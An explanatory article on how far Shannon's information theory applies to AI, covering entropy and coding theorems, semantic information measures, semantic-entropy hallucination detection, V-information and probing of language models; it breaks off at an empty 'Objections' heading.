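# Limits of applying Shannon's information theory to AI: meaning, computation and usable information

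## What did Shannon prove, and what did he warn against in 1956?

Information theory is the mathematics of storing and sending messages. It determines how far a message can be compressed without loss and how fast it can travel over a noisy line and still arrive intact. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded the field with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). People now also use his theorems to argue about artificial intelligence, for example that a model cannot improve by training on its own output. Such arguments are limited because Shannon's theory ignores what a message means and puts no limit on how much computing the sender and receiver may do. Two newer measures, V-information (Xu and colleagues, 2020) and epiplexity (Finzi and colleagues, 2026), try to account for limits on computing by defining information relative to an observer with limited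 means.

### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon treated a message as one choice out of a set of possible messages. The engineer does not know in advance which one the sender will pick, so the system has to work for all of them, and what matters is how uncertain the choice is. Entropy measures that uncertainty. For a random variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

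The unit is the bit, and H(X) is the average number of bits it takes to record the outcome of X. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, of which heads contribute 0.137 and tails 0.332. Shannon showed that, apart from the choice of unit, only this formula meets three requirements: it should vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and add up properly when one choice is split into two successive ones. His theory did not depend on this derivation, and he thought the definition was justified by what one could prove with it.

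Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information is symmetric, so X provides exactly as much information about Y as Y does about X. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the listener's sight and a witness reports the result, wrongly one time in ten. The listener has 1 bit of uncertainty before the report and 0.469 bits afterwards, the same as for the biased coin above. The report therefore provides 0.531 bits of information.

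Shannon used a similar case to show why subtracting the errors gives the wrong rate of transmission. A line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, and noise flips one in a hundred. The rate is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty reduces the rate by 81 bits a second. If the noise flipped half the digits, subtracting the errors would give 500 bits a second, but the mutual information would be zero because the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

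### The three theorems

Shannon's source coding theorem shows that data can be compressed to about their entropy, but no further. His example is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code with two binary digits for every letter uses 2 bits per letter. The code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 uses 1.75 bits per letter on average, which is exactly the source's entropy.

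The biased coin is harder to encode efficiently, because a code that handles one toss at a time must use at least one digit per toss. Coding the tosses in pairs, with the shortest codeword for two heads, lowers the average to 0.645 digits per toss, and coding them in threes lowers it to 0.533. Longer blocks can bring the average arbitrarily close to 0.469. This works because a long run of N tosses almost always has close to the expected share of heads, and there are only about 2^(N·H) such sequences. For 1,000 tosses of the biased coin, that is roughly 2^469 of the 2^1000 possible sequences. An encoder can number them with about 469 digits and give longer codewords to the rare remainder. It cannot use far fewer digits, because there are too few shorter strings to give each of these sequences its own codeword.

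Shannon's channel coding theorem sets the limit on the rate of reliable communication over a noisy channel. This limit is the channel's capacity, C, which is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. For a line that flips one binary digit in ten, C is 0.531 bits per digit. Shannon proved that at any rate below C, some code makes errors as rare as desired. At any rate above C, no code does, and the receiver is left with uncertainty at least equal to the excess over C. Near-perfect reliability therefore doesn't require the rate to fall towards zero, as it does when each digit is simply repeated. Sending every digit three times and taking the majority cuts errors from 10% to 2.8%, at a third of the speed, and sending it five times cuts them to 0.9%, at a fifth of the speed.

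These coding theorems show that no code can compress below the entropy or communicate reliably above the capacity, and that some codes come arbitrarily close to those limits. For noisy channels, Shannon proved that good codes exist by imagining codewords picked at random. He averaged the error over all the codes that could result and showed that the average shrinks towards zero as the codewords get longer. At least one code must do as well as the average, but the proof does not identify it. Shannon noted that following the proof to build a code would generally be impractical.

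Shannon did give one example of a code that exactly reaches capacity, for an artificial channel. Noise in this channel acts on blocks of seven binary digits and either leaves a block unchanged or flips one digit, with all eight cases equally likely. Identifying the case takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which leaves at most 4 bits per block for the message. A code by Richard Hamming, another Bell Laboratories mathematician, reaches this limit. Four digits carry the message and three are parity checks, whose results give the position of the wrong digit in binary.

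In practice, Shannon's theory was more useful for ruling out designs than for producing them. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, a memoir, Shannon's colleague Pierce (1973) compared the theory to the laws of thermodynamics because it stopped ingenious people from inventing transmission schemes that amounted to perpetual motion. Engineers had also hoped to derive designs mechanically from the mathematics, but this mostly failed for serious problems.

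The data-processing inequality is a limit with no promise attached. It covers any chain X → Y → Z in which Z comes from Y alone, and under that condition no processing of Y, whether fixed or random, can increase the information about X. The proof in Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory* (1991), a standard textbook, uses the chain rule, which splits the information that two variables jointly carry about a third. One can do the splitting in either order:

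I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Z depends on X only through Y, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Y|Z) ≥ 0. Therefore, I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z).

If a second witness hears the first one's report of the coin toss and passes it on, again with one error in ten, the second report is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.320 bits about the toss, down from 0.531. However the second witness processes the first report, the figure cannot exceed 0.531. The theorem would not apply if the second witness had also glimpsed the coin, because some of the information would then not come from the first report. Processing doesn't always lose relevant information. Someone estimating a coin's bias from a hundred independent tosses can forget their order and keep only the number of heads without losing any information about the bias.

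### What Shannon assumed

Shannon's theorems assume that the probabilities of a source are known. He modelled a source as a random process, and he approximated English by sampling letters according to their frequencies, then according to the frequencies of pairs and triples. Pierce thought this model described many sources fairly well but few exactly, and he remarked that the probabilities of English text cannot be known and do not exist in any precise sense. Shannon's own estimates for English depended on how well the next letter was predicted. In 1948 he considered structure over stretches of about eight letters and estimated that English was roughly half redundant, which comes to about 2.4 bits a character. In 1951 he used a better predictor, a person guessing each next letter of a text, and his estimate fell to about 1 bit, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3.

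He also set meaning aside, as irrelevant to the engineering problem.

The remaining, less conspicuous assumption is that the encoder and decoder can compute without limit. A decoder that follows Shannon's proof has to find the one codeword that could plausibly have produced the received signal. At a rate of half a bit per digit, a block of 1,000 digits has 2^500 codewords to search. The theorem does not account for that work. Shannon was aware of the gap between principle and practice, and gave the digits of π as an example. A machine that calculates them has zero entropy because its output is certain, and in principle nobody needs to send them over a channel, because the receiver could build a second machine. He granted that this might be impractical, in which case an engineer could choose to treat the digits as random. Pierce also complained that theorists usually ignore the storage needed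 for the code book, which could take up as much of a computer's memory as the message, or more.

Language models fit the theory closely in one respect, because their training loss is a code length. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an event of probability p calls for a codeword of about −log₂ p binary digits. Arithmetic coding comes within a couple of digits of that ideal for a whole text. Training lowers the average of −log p for the tokens that actually came next, so it minimises the length of the compressed text, as Delétang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The model's probabilities stand in for the true ones, which nobody knows, and errors in them make the code longer on average. For example, encoding the biased coin as if it were fair takes 1 bit per toss instead of 0.469.

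Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, rank 80 models by how well they compress newly published text. The best of the larger models they highlight, Gemma-4-31B, compresses English fiction to 9.17% of its original size and averages 6.0% over 14 kinds of text. The fiction figure equals 0.73 bits per byte, which is within the range Shannon got from his human guesser, though the comparison is loose because his alphabet had only 26 letters and a space. These figures also leave out the space needed to store the model, which plays the role of Pierce's code book. At two bytes each, the model's 31.3 billion parameters take up about 63 gigabytes, far more than the 7,000 short documents in the test.

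### "The Bandwagon"

By the early 1950s the theory had admirers well outside telephone engineering. Soni and Goodman, in the chapter *TMI* of their Shannon biography *A Mind at Play* (2017), describe a December 1953 article in the business magazine *Fortune* that placed information theory alongside relativity and quantum theory. Shannon had seen a draft and liked the reporting, but he asked the writer, Francis Bello, for a more modest opening and did not get one. Another paper proposed studying birdsong as communication in the presence of noise, and using the words "information theory" had become an easy way to get research money.

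In December 1955, Louis de Rosa, chair of the Institute of Radio Engineers' Professional Group on Information Theory, asked its members which fields the group should cover. *In which fields do we graze?* (De Rosa, 1955) summarizes the opinions he had heard. Some members feared the group would become purely academic if it left applications to other specialists. Others wanted to include psychology and biology and to follow communication all the way from one brain to another. Still others wanted to keep to radio, electronics and wire, with no ties even to computers or television. De Rosa asked for more views and did not take a side.

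Shannon replied in March 1956 with *The bandwagon*, a 573-word editorial. He wrote that information theory had become "something of a scientific bandwagon". He found its popularity pleasant but dangerous, because its "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people noticed that a few exciting words do not solve all their problems.

Shannon argued that the hard core of information theory is a branch of mathematics, a strictly deductive system, and that its basic results have a specific focus that need not be relevant to psychology, economics or other social sciences. A theorem holds wherever its premises hold, but whether a mind or a market satisfies those premises is a question of fact. Applying the theory to a new field therefore takes "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification", not just a translation of its words. Shannon's example was the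 human being as an ideal decoder. The coding theorem establishes that a decoder of that quality is possible, but it gives no reason to think that any particular listener is one. If people do behave like ideal decoders in some situations, Shannon argued, that is an experimental fact and not a mathematical one, and researchers have to test it under a wide variety of conditions.

Pierce later described an example of this problem. In 1951, Jacobson published estimates of the information capacity of the senses, about 50,000 bits a second for the ear and 4.3 million for the eye. Pierce found these unreasonably high and doubted that they measured a rate in Shannon's sense, because nobody could specify the source or the destination inside a nervous system. Shannon's 1951 guessing experiment also applied the theory to a person, but he measured how well a reader predicts text instead of assuming it.

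In the editorial, Shannon also advised his own colleagues to raise their critical standards and publish a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones. Soni and Goodman write that the editorial had the intended effect. Their evidence is mostly recollections of Shannon's character and irritation, which clearly show that he was sincere but not that researchers changed what they published.

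In his 1956 editorial, Shannon expected many of information theory's concepts to prove useful in other fields and called some of the results there already promising. He objected to borrowing the vocabulary without doing the work, which the name of the field made easy. Robert Fano, who worked on the theory at MIT, told an interviewer that neither he nor Shannon liked the term "information theory", because it suggests a theory about information when the subject is the transmission of information. Shannon was not writing about AI. He mentioned computing machines, cybernetics and automation only as fashionable fields that helped to make information theory popular, so anyone who cites the editorial against a claim about language models is applying its standard to a case he did not discuss.

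## Does a count of bits say anything about meaning?

In 1948, Shannon granted that messages usually refer to something, but he left meaning out of his theory because he considered it irrelevant to the engineering problem. Entropy therefore depends only on how probable the alternatives are, whatever they mean.

Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, explained the theory to general readers in *The Mathematics of Communication* (1949) and, at more length, in his book with Shannon, *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949). He imagined a sender who can transmit either the King James Bible or the word "Yes". If both are equally likely, the choice carries 1 bit of information, which a single relay can signal by being open or closed.

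Weaver distinguished three levels of communication. The technical level is about how accurately the symbols arrive, the semantic level is about how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness level is about whether that meaning changes the receiver's conduct as the sender wished. Shannon's theorems are about the technical level. Weaver argued that they also limit the other two, because meaning and influence depend on the symbols that arrive. He was right about this, but he also thought that the technical theory was, to a significant degree, a theory of meaning. He only sketched how that might work. He proposed adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram, which would decode each message a second time to suit its audience, but he gave no way to measure what it did.

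Weaver did see why checking for understanding is hard. If Mr. X may not have understood Mr. Y, asking Mr. X does not settle the matter, because he may not have understood the question either. Weaver's footnote describes the horses of Elberfeld, which seemed to do arithmetic but were reacting to movements of their trainer's head. Their owner asked the horses whether they could see such small movements, and used the "No" they spelled out to answer his critics.

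### Three ways to say Paris

Suppose the answer to "What is the capital of France?" is equally likely to be "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". As strings, the answers have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. As meanings they have an entropy of 0, because all three say the same thing. In general,

H(string) = H(meaning) + H(string | meaning),

provided that each string has one meaning. In this example, all the uncertainty is about the wording. If the third answer were "Lyon" instead, the total would still be 1.58 bits, but 0.92 of them would be uncertainty about the meaning and 0.67 about the wording.

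Shannon's formula therefore works for meanings too, once someone has used another method to group the strings that mean the same thing.

### Measuring a sentence by what it rules out

The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel tried to measure what a sentence asserts. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), they complained that people kept drawing conclusions about meaning from a theory that officially excluded it. Their own theory starts with a list of every state of the world that a simple language can describe. The content of a sentence is the set of states it rules out. Their running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so it has 64 possible results. "A is a young male and B is a young female" fits four of these and rules out the other 60.

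They measured content in two ways. If m is the total probability of the states that a sentence leaves open, then

cont = 1 − m and inf = −log₂ m.

For two independent yes-or-no sentences A and B, with four equally likely cases, the values are:

| Sentence | Cases left open | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| A | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A or B | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.415 |
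| A or not A (a tautology) | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A and not A (a contradiction) | 0 of 4 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because neither fits every intuition. If A and B are independent, B should add as much after A as it would alone. With inf it does, but with cont it adds only 0.25, because A has already ruled out half of what B rules out. However, inf can give two sentences together a higher value than the sum of their separate values. Suppose an object has one of 64 equally likely properties. A list that narrows these to 32 gives 1 bit, and so does a second list of 32. If the lists share only one property, together they identify the object's property and give 6 bits.

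The formula for inf looks like Shannon's, but it applies to a single sentence, and its probabilities come from the structure of a language instead of the frequency of messages. It also deals with the Paris problem, since logically equivalent sentences rule out the same states. But it measures only how much a sentence rules out. In the census, "A is male" and "B is old" each have 1 bit, although they state different facts about different people.

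Someone also has to choose the language and the weights. Carnap and Bar-Hillel pointed out that the obvious choice, equal weights for all states, would make it impossible to learn from experience. However many young inhabitants the census-taker met, the chance that the next one was young would stay at one half. For scientific use, they wanted weights that make a property more probable in new cases once someone has observed it in others.

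### Is a contradiction informative?

A contradiction rules out every state, so both measures give it the highest value. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, describing a contradiction as "too informative to be true". In their theory, a sentence can be informative without being true.

In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, the philosopher Floridi called this result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. It means that "a triangle has four sides" contains more information than "the earth has only one moon". He argued that information has to be true, and that false information is not information, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. He measured each sentence's distance ϑ from the actual state of the world and defined its informativeness as 1 − ϑ². Tautologies have a distance of 1 and contradictions have a distance of −1, so both have an informativeness of 0.

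Floridi's worked model has 64 states, like the census. A complete and correct description scores 1. A true sentence that leaves n states open has a distance of n/64, so "A is male" scores 0.75 if A is male. A complete description with e mistakes among its six facts has a distance of −e/6, so it scores 0.97 with one mistake. He accepted that a slightly wrong description can be more useful than a true but vague one.

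*Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (2025) notes that earlier critics had assumed Floridi's construction was correct. But the construction has at least one flaw, because it assigns a distance of −1 to a description with all six facts wrong. Floridi's own conditions reserve that value for contradictions, and this description is of a possible state. By Shannon's measure, a witness who always lies about a coin toss provides 1 bit, as much as one who never lies, because a listener who knows the witness always lies can reverse the report. Floridi's score is also of little use to someone who needs the message, because calculating it requires knowing the actual state.

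Other philosophers object to the truth condition. A traveller who misses a train because of a wrong timetable was still acting on it, as a traveller with a correct one would be, so explaining what people do requires a notion of information that covers both cases. These critics distinguish what a sentence contains from how informative it is to someone, so a contradiction can have the most content and still inform nobody. This removes the paradox with a smaller change than Floridi's condition, because it leaves the original measure intact. The paradox doesn't arise for entropy, which is an average over messages that might arrive, so an impossible message adds nothing to it.

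### What a valid argument adds

The other difficulty is with logic and mathematics. If one sentence implies another, the second adds 0 bits to the first. Carnap and Bar-Hillel stated that "17 × 19 = 323" carries no semantic information, and that a theorem of geometry carries none for someone who has the axioms. In the early 1970s the logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, because people do learn from proofs.

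The zero follows from the kind of reader the theory assumes. Carnap and Bar-Hillel described an "ideal" receiver with a perfect memory, who knows all of logic and mathematics and sees every consequence of a sentence at once. Such a receiver has already ruled out every state that the premises exclude, and a valid conclusion excludes no others. A person who has the premises but hasn't worked through them still has states left to rule out. Carnap and Bar-Hillel compared their receiver to the ideal gas of physics, and acknowledged that in a psychological sense the same theorem could be highly informative to some people.

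Hintikka replied by defining a second quantity, surface information, which a deduction can increase. He considered languages that describe relations between individuals. In such a language, a description of the world can look possible but contain a contradiction that appears only when the reasoner considers more individuals together. Surface information counts such a description as possible until the contradiction appears, so a proof that eliminates one adds surface information. No mechanical procedure can find all these contradictions, so the gain is real even for a very powerful reasoner. But Hintikka's reply doesn't help with simpler logic, where sentences are combined only with "and", "or" and "not". Valid deductions there still add no surface information, although checking one by brute force takes 2ⁿ cases for n basic sentences.

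Marcello D'Agostino and Floridi addressed that gap in 2009. Some steps in a deduction use only what the reasoner already has, such as concluding B from "A or B" and "not A". Others require a temporary assumption. To get C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", the reasoner can suppose A and reach C, then suppose B and reach C. Neither A nor B was given, so D'Agostino and Floridi called such assumptions virtual information. They considered a proof more informative the more deeply it has to nest these assumptions. A computer can check all the deductions up to any fixed depth in a reasonable time, and removing the limit on depth gives ordinary logic. Their account ranks deductions by difficulty but does not give them a value in bits.

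Both replies drop the assumption that the reasoner sees every consequence at once, and neither changes what the sentences mean.

### Entropy over meanings as a lie detector

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used the difference between strings and meanings to detect language model answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change from one random draw to the next. The three Paris wordings come from their paper.

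In the semantic entropy method, a model answers the same question ten times. A second model judges which answers imply each other, given the question, and puts those answers into one group. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups. If eight answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the simplest version gives 0.72 bits, however the answers are worded.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and on five sets of questions. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On average over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy scored 0.790, ordinary entropy over wordings scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. Sorting answers by meaning clearly improved the detection of wrong answers, at least for models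 of that generation.

The second model does that sorting, and it can separate answers that should be grouped together. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Later implementations sort answers differently. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, judges implication with a different model from the one used in some earlier versions. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose numerical representations have a similarity above 0.75, without testing implication. Similar sentences need not imply each other, so two papers that report "semantic entropy" may be measuring different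 things.

Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently, because it detects only disagreement among answers. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it ten times and score 0, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged. *Semantic Energy* (2025) focuses on cases where low semantic entropy indicates a reliable answer. In those cases, an alternative score improved detection by more than 13% on average.

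In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a related weakness in long answers, where a model that has made one unsupported claim tends to continue confidently from it. The study tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In runs of consecutive unsupported claims, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later claims than on the first. The later claims were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). These averages cover only unsupported claims, so they do not give the detector's error rate, but they show that its signal was weaker, on average, for the later claims, which made up most of the errors.

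### Compression and human concepts

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used information theory to compare people's concepts with those of models. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. They then extracted embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, from more than 40 models and used an algorithm to sort the embeddings into as many groups as people use.

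The groups matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.45 with embeddings from the input layer and about 0.55 with those from their best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which equals or beats models a hundred times its size. For most models, though, the correlation with human ratings of typicality was below 0.2.

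Shani and colleagues compared compression by adding two quantities, with a weight to balance them. The first is the mutual information between items and groups, which is lower when there is more compression. For eight items, it is 1 bit if they are split into two groups of four and 3 bits if each is left on its own. The second is the spread of the embeddings within each group, used as a measure of lost meaning. Models achieved a better balance of the two than people did. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance.

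That conclusion depends heavily on using spread to represent meaning. Shani and colleagues adapted a method that compresses data while keeping information about a chosen variable, but they had no such variable for meaning, so they used closeness between embeddings. People have no embeddings, so the formula measures the spread of their categories in a model's embedding space. The algorithm that formed the models' groups is designed to find groups with low spread in that same space, so the comparison favors the models. The typicality result is less open to this objection because the ratings came from people, but the reported correlations use input-layer embeddings, which represent a word before the model has processed any context.

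## How much information can an observer with limited computation use?

Mutual information takes no account of the computing it takes to use a message. Two ciphers show how much difference that can make.

In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. The sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged. An eavesdropper who intercepts a 1 knows that either the message had a 1 and the key a 0, or the reverse, and both key values are equally likely. The ciphertext has zero mutual information with the message, so no amount of computation can extract anything about the message from it.

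RSA, a cipher used across the internet, has a public key that contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting requires the primes or something equivalent. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could factor the product and read everything, so the ciphertext and public key together determine the message, and their mutual information with the message equals its entropy. But with a large enough key and proper padding, an eavesdropper with a realistic amount of time can do little better than guess.

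The key size needed for security depends on the attack methods available. In September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs) and factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). In November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit keys, while keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). A day earlier, the tracker America 2.0 had found no published method behind the rumours (*RSA Encryption*, 2026). Better attacks do not change the mutual information between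 a ciphertext and its message, which was already complete.

### V-information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces Shannon's unlimited observer with one who may use only certain prediction rules. The set of allowed rules, called the predictive family V, might contain all linear models or all neural networks of a given design. Each rule f takes an observed value x, or no input (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible value of Y.

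The only condition on V is that the observer must be able to ignore the input. If a rule in V returns a set of probabilities for some input, V must also contain a rule that returns those probabilities for every input. Most machine learning models meet this condition, because setting the weights on the input to zero makes them ignore it.

The log loss of a rule is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, as in language model training. V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that rules in V can achieve, without and with X:

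H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the rules f in V reach or approach. V-information is the difference that X makes:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Suppose X consists of two fair bits, A and B, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Let V be logistic regression, which computes a score s = c + w₁A + w₂B and turns it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that Y = 1. To predict Y well, it would need high scores for (0,1) and (1,0) and low scores for (0,0) and (1,1). But the scores in each pair add up to the same total, 2c + w₁ + w₂. Compared with always predicting a probability of 1/2, any reduction in log loss on some cases is therefore matched or outweighed by increases on the others.

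To make that exact, let t be the score when Y = 0 and minus the score when Y = 1. The loss in each case is log₂(1 + e^t), and the four values of t add up to zero. This function curves upwards, so the average loss is at least the loss at t = 0, which is 1 bit. The best prediction that ignores X also has an average loss of 1 bit, so the V-information is 0.

A fixed processing step can compute Z, the exclusive-or of A and B, and the logistic regression can then use Z instead. A rule with a score of 5 when Z = 1 and −5 when Z = 0 has a loss of about 0.01 bits. Scores of larger magnitude bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. Processing has raised the V-information from 0 to 1 bit, an increase that the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information.

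### Properties and estimation

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. It is never negative, because an observer who gains nothing from X can ignore X, and it is zero if X and Y are independent. For linear rules with a fixed amount of Gaussian error, it reduces to the variance in Y that a linear regression on X explains.

V-information can change depending on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but factoring their product seems to be hard. If V contains every rule that a computer can run in a reasonable time, the primes therefore provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

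V-information can also be larger than mutual information. Suppose X and Y are the same fair coin toss, and V contains only rules that give heads a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. Without X, the best rule has an average log loss of 3.33 bits, because half the time it gives the actual outcome a probability of only 0.01. With X, the loss is 0.01 bits. The V-information is therefore 3.31 bits, although the mutual information is only 1 bit, the entropy of the toss. This can't happen when V includes a rule that matches the overall frequencies of Y, as it does for ordinary classifiers.

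Xu and colleagues proved that a sample is enough to estimate V-information reliably, provided no rule in V makes the log loss extremely large. With high probability, the error stays below a bound that grows with the flexibility of V and typically halves when the sample size quadruples. Mutual information is much harder to estimate for complex data. One popular estimator, CPC, can't return more than log₂ N bits from a batch of N examples, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Another, NWJ, has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/N even at its best, where I is the true mutual information in nats (about 1.44 bits each). If I is 10, it takes about 22,000 examples to bring this minimum down to 1.

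### Four experiments

In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues generated data from known trees of 7 to 20 variables, with ten numbers per variable, and tried to recover the trees from 10 to 5,000 samples. The standard method picks the tree whose links have the largest total mutual information. They replaced mutual information with V-information and compared the results with those from three mutual information estimators that used the same neural network design. Over ten repetitions, V-information gave far fewer wrong links at all sample sizes in the simulations they highlight, even though neither of the two families they tried matched the process that generated the data. In one simulation, they recovered the whole tree from only about 100 samples using a Gaussian family.

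The task in the gene experiment was to work out which genes regulate which, using 660 simulated data points on 20 genes. V contained cubic polynomials with Gaussian error. V-information outperformed four established estimators of mutual information at every fraction of the data tested. Some of this advantage may come from its asymmetry, since mutual information is symmetric and cannot show which of two genes regulates the other.

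The video experiment used 10,000 clips of two moving digits, each 20 frames long, and a neural network that predicts one frame from another. V-information fell as frames got further apart, and the resulting tree put all 20 frames in the right order. A second version made the motion deterministic, which gave every pair of frames the same mutual information, so mutual information could not reveal the order. V-information still recovered the order for frames less than nine steps apart, although less regularly, because the network tended to overfit.

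The last experiment was about hiding a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age. A common method trains a representation of people's data against an adversary that tries to predict the attribute, until the adversary fails. Xu and colleagues pointed out that this minimises V-information for the adversary's family of rules. On three standard datasets, they trained representations against one family and attacked them with another. The families were a weighted average over similar training examples, a two-layer network and a three-layer network. Representations usually revealed the least information to the family they had been trained against. In one case, a two-layer network could still predict the attribute from features trained to defeat the weighted average, with a score of 0.857, where guessing would score 0.5.

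### The puzzle about probes

To learn what a language model represents internally, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the language model's internal state. If the probe predicts the property accurately, they conclude that the language model encodes it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) treats probing as estimating the mutual information between a network's internal state and a linguistic property, such as part of speech. Because the network computes that state from the sentence, no layer can contain more information about the property than the sentence does. If different sentences also produce different states, which is almost certain for the language model BERT, the two amounts are equal. A perfect probe of BERT would therefore measure only how much information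 sentences contain about parts of speech, which doesn't depend on BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT in 11 languages with fastText, which gives each word the same representation in every context. BERT's state identifies the word, so in theory it cannot contain less information than fastText's representation. But with the best probes they could train, BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages. The largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean, and in Turkish BERT gave 0.13 bits less. Limited training data made it hard for a probe to extract from BERT what it could easily get from fastText. They concluded that the field needed a definition of "ease of extraction", and mentioned that V-information might already provide one.

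*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) argues that probes should measure V-information, the information an observer with limited computation can use, because a network does useful work when it makes a property easier to predict. For example, an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but the readable version is plainly more useful.

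Hewitt and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the usual comparison between a probe on a layer and a probe on the words alone. If a layer represents parts of speech only for ambiguous words, its probe would do worse than the one on the words, even though the layer adds information the words lack. They instead gave one probe both the word representation and the layer, gave another only the word representation, and subtracted one score from the other. In ELMo, an older language model, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from information that the word alone already provided. In RoBERTa, another model, part-of-speech information missing from the input layer also lasted into deeper layers than earlier results had suggested. The correction made no difference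 for named entities and sentiment.

V-information assumes that the observer has found the best rule in V, however many examples that takes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proposes a measure that depends on the amount of data. The observer starts with prior beliefs, updates them on N examples and then makes predictions. The information in X is how much X improves those predictions, and it can be negative if X is misleading. As N grows, the measure approaches V-information, or mutual information if the observer's possible beliefs include the truth. With few examples of grammatical relations between words, representations from BERT and similar models made predictions worse than using no representation at all, because the probe overfitted, while fastText still improved them. The measure describes ease of extraction better when data are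 scarce, but it requires a whole learning curve instead of one number.

### Scoring single examples

V-information is an average, and researchers now often use the score of each example. Pointwise V-information compares the best rule without input, g, with the best rule that sees the input, g′:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

If g gives the correct label a probability of 1/3 and g′ raises it to 0.9, the score is 1.43 bits. If g′ lowers it to 0.1, the score is −1.74 bits, and the model would have done better on this example without the input. A high score means the example is easy for that kind of model. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses these scores to shrink training sets for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

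In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) applied the method to more than six million product listings on the marketplace Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to predict its decision with and without the listing's text. After the release of ChatGPT, listings contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the decision, over 40% of the largest possible increase. This means the text became more useful for predicting GPT-5-mini's decisions, whether it selected or rejected the product. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information people could use. The data are observational, so they do not show that sellers were deliberately writing for AI systems.

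### Objections

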